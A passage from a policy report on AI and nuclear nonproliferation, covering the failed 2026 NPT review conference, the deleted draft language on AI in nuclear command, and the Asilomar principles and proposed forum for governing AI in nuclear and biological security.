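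Fairness is the larger obstacle. Countries that read Article IV of the treaty as a right to enrich would have to give it up, while the nuclear powers and others with existing plants would be under great pressure to keep them. A rule that applied only to newcomers would resemble the inequality that many governments already resent in the treaty. Faster research could also weaken the economic case, because a country that could build a small plant cheaply would have less reason to buy a share in someone else's.

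### The review conference and the Asilomar process

The treaty's review conference, which normally meets every five years, is the natural place for governments to agree on such measures. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The conference's president said that more than one section caused difficulties, but that a sentence on Iran was a very important reason for the failure. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that American diplomats insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that negotiators had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

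An earlier draft called for human control of nuclear weapon systems at all times and for reducing the risks from AI. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* says the next version replaced this with a single mention of discussions on emerging technologies. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the original language in earlier drafts.

The deleted passage was about AI in the command of nuclear weapons, not safeguards or secret enrichment, and keeping it would have given the IAEA no new power. The deletion is better evidence of how hard it is to reach agreement in the forum. One government's opposition may have been enough to remove a sentence on a risk that most countries recognise, so a proposal to widen inspections would face a much harder fight. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR,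 found continuing divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

Some specialists have begun working outside the treaty. On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people from governments, universities, American national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, then a new technology. On 18 June the organisers published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026).

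Several of the principles apply to secret enrichment. Developers should assess what their models can do before release and accept stronger oversight as the risks rise. AI tools for verification should meet existing standards for explaining their results and leave people accountable, and their owners should protect them so that governments cannot use them to learn how to evade detection. Restrictions on access to dangerous capabilities should come with efforts to reduce the incentives for acquiring them. This last principle combines the positions of the two camps that Jenkins describes, and it is a fair answer to countries that see every new control as an attempt to hold them back.

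The organisers themselves adopted the principles after the discussions, and they do not bind any government or company. Herzog also co-wrote the model of concealment and detection, so the overlap between its recommendations and the principles is not independent confirmation.

*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent forum, the most practical idea to come out of Asilomar. AI developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Companies may be the first to see a new capability, and weapons specialists can judge whether it is dangerous. The cryptography findings showed that this exchange can happen informally between a few American companies and one government. A forum could give other governments, and perhaps the IAEA, a way to learn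 about new capabilities too.

Secrecy rules would bar an American company from describing a sensitive enrichment result to an international meeting, so the forum would probably issue general warnings and leave governments to exchange the details. The forum also could not reach states that train their own models for secret work. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that many companies and investors do not yet see nuclear restraint as their responsibility, and that a process run by powerful Western countries and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. They report that several leading AI companies and a number of states support continuing the effort. The organisers plan a second conference for April 2027, with UNIDIR as a partner. The treaty's members will hold their next review conference in 2031 if they keep to their usual timetable.
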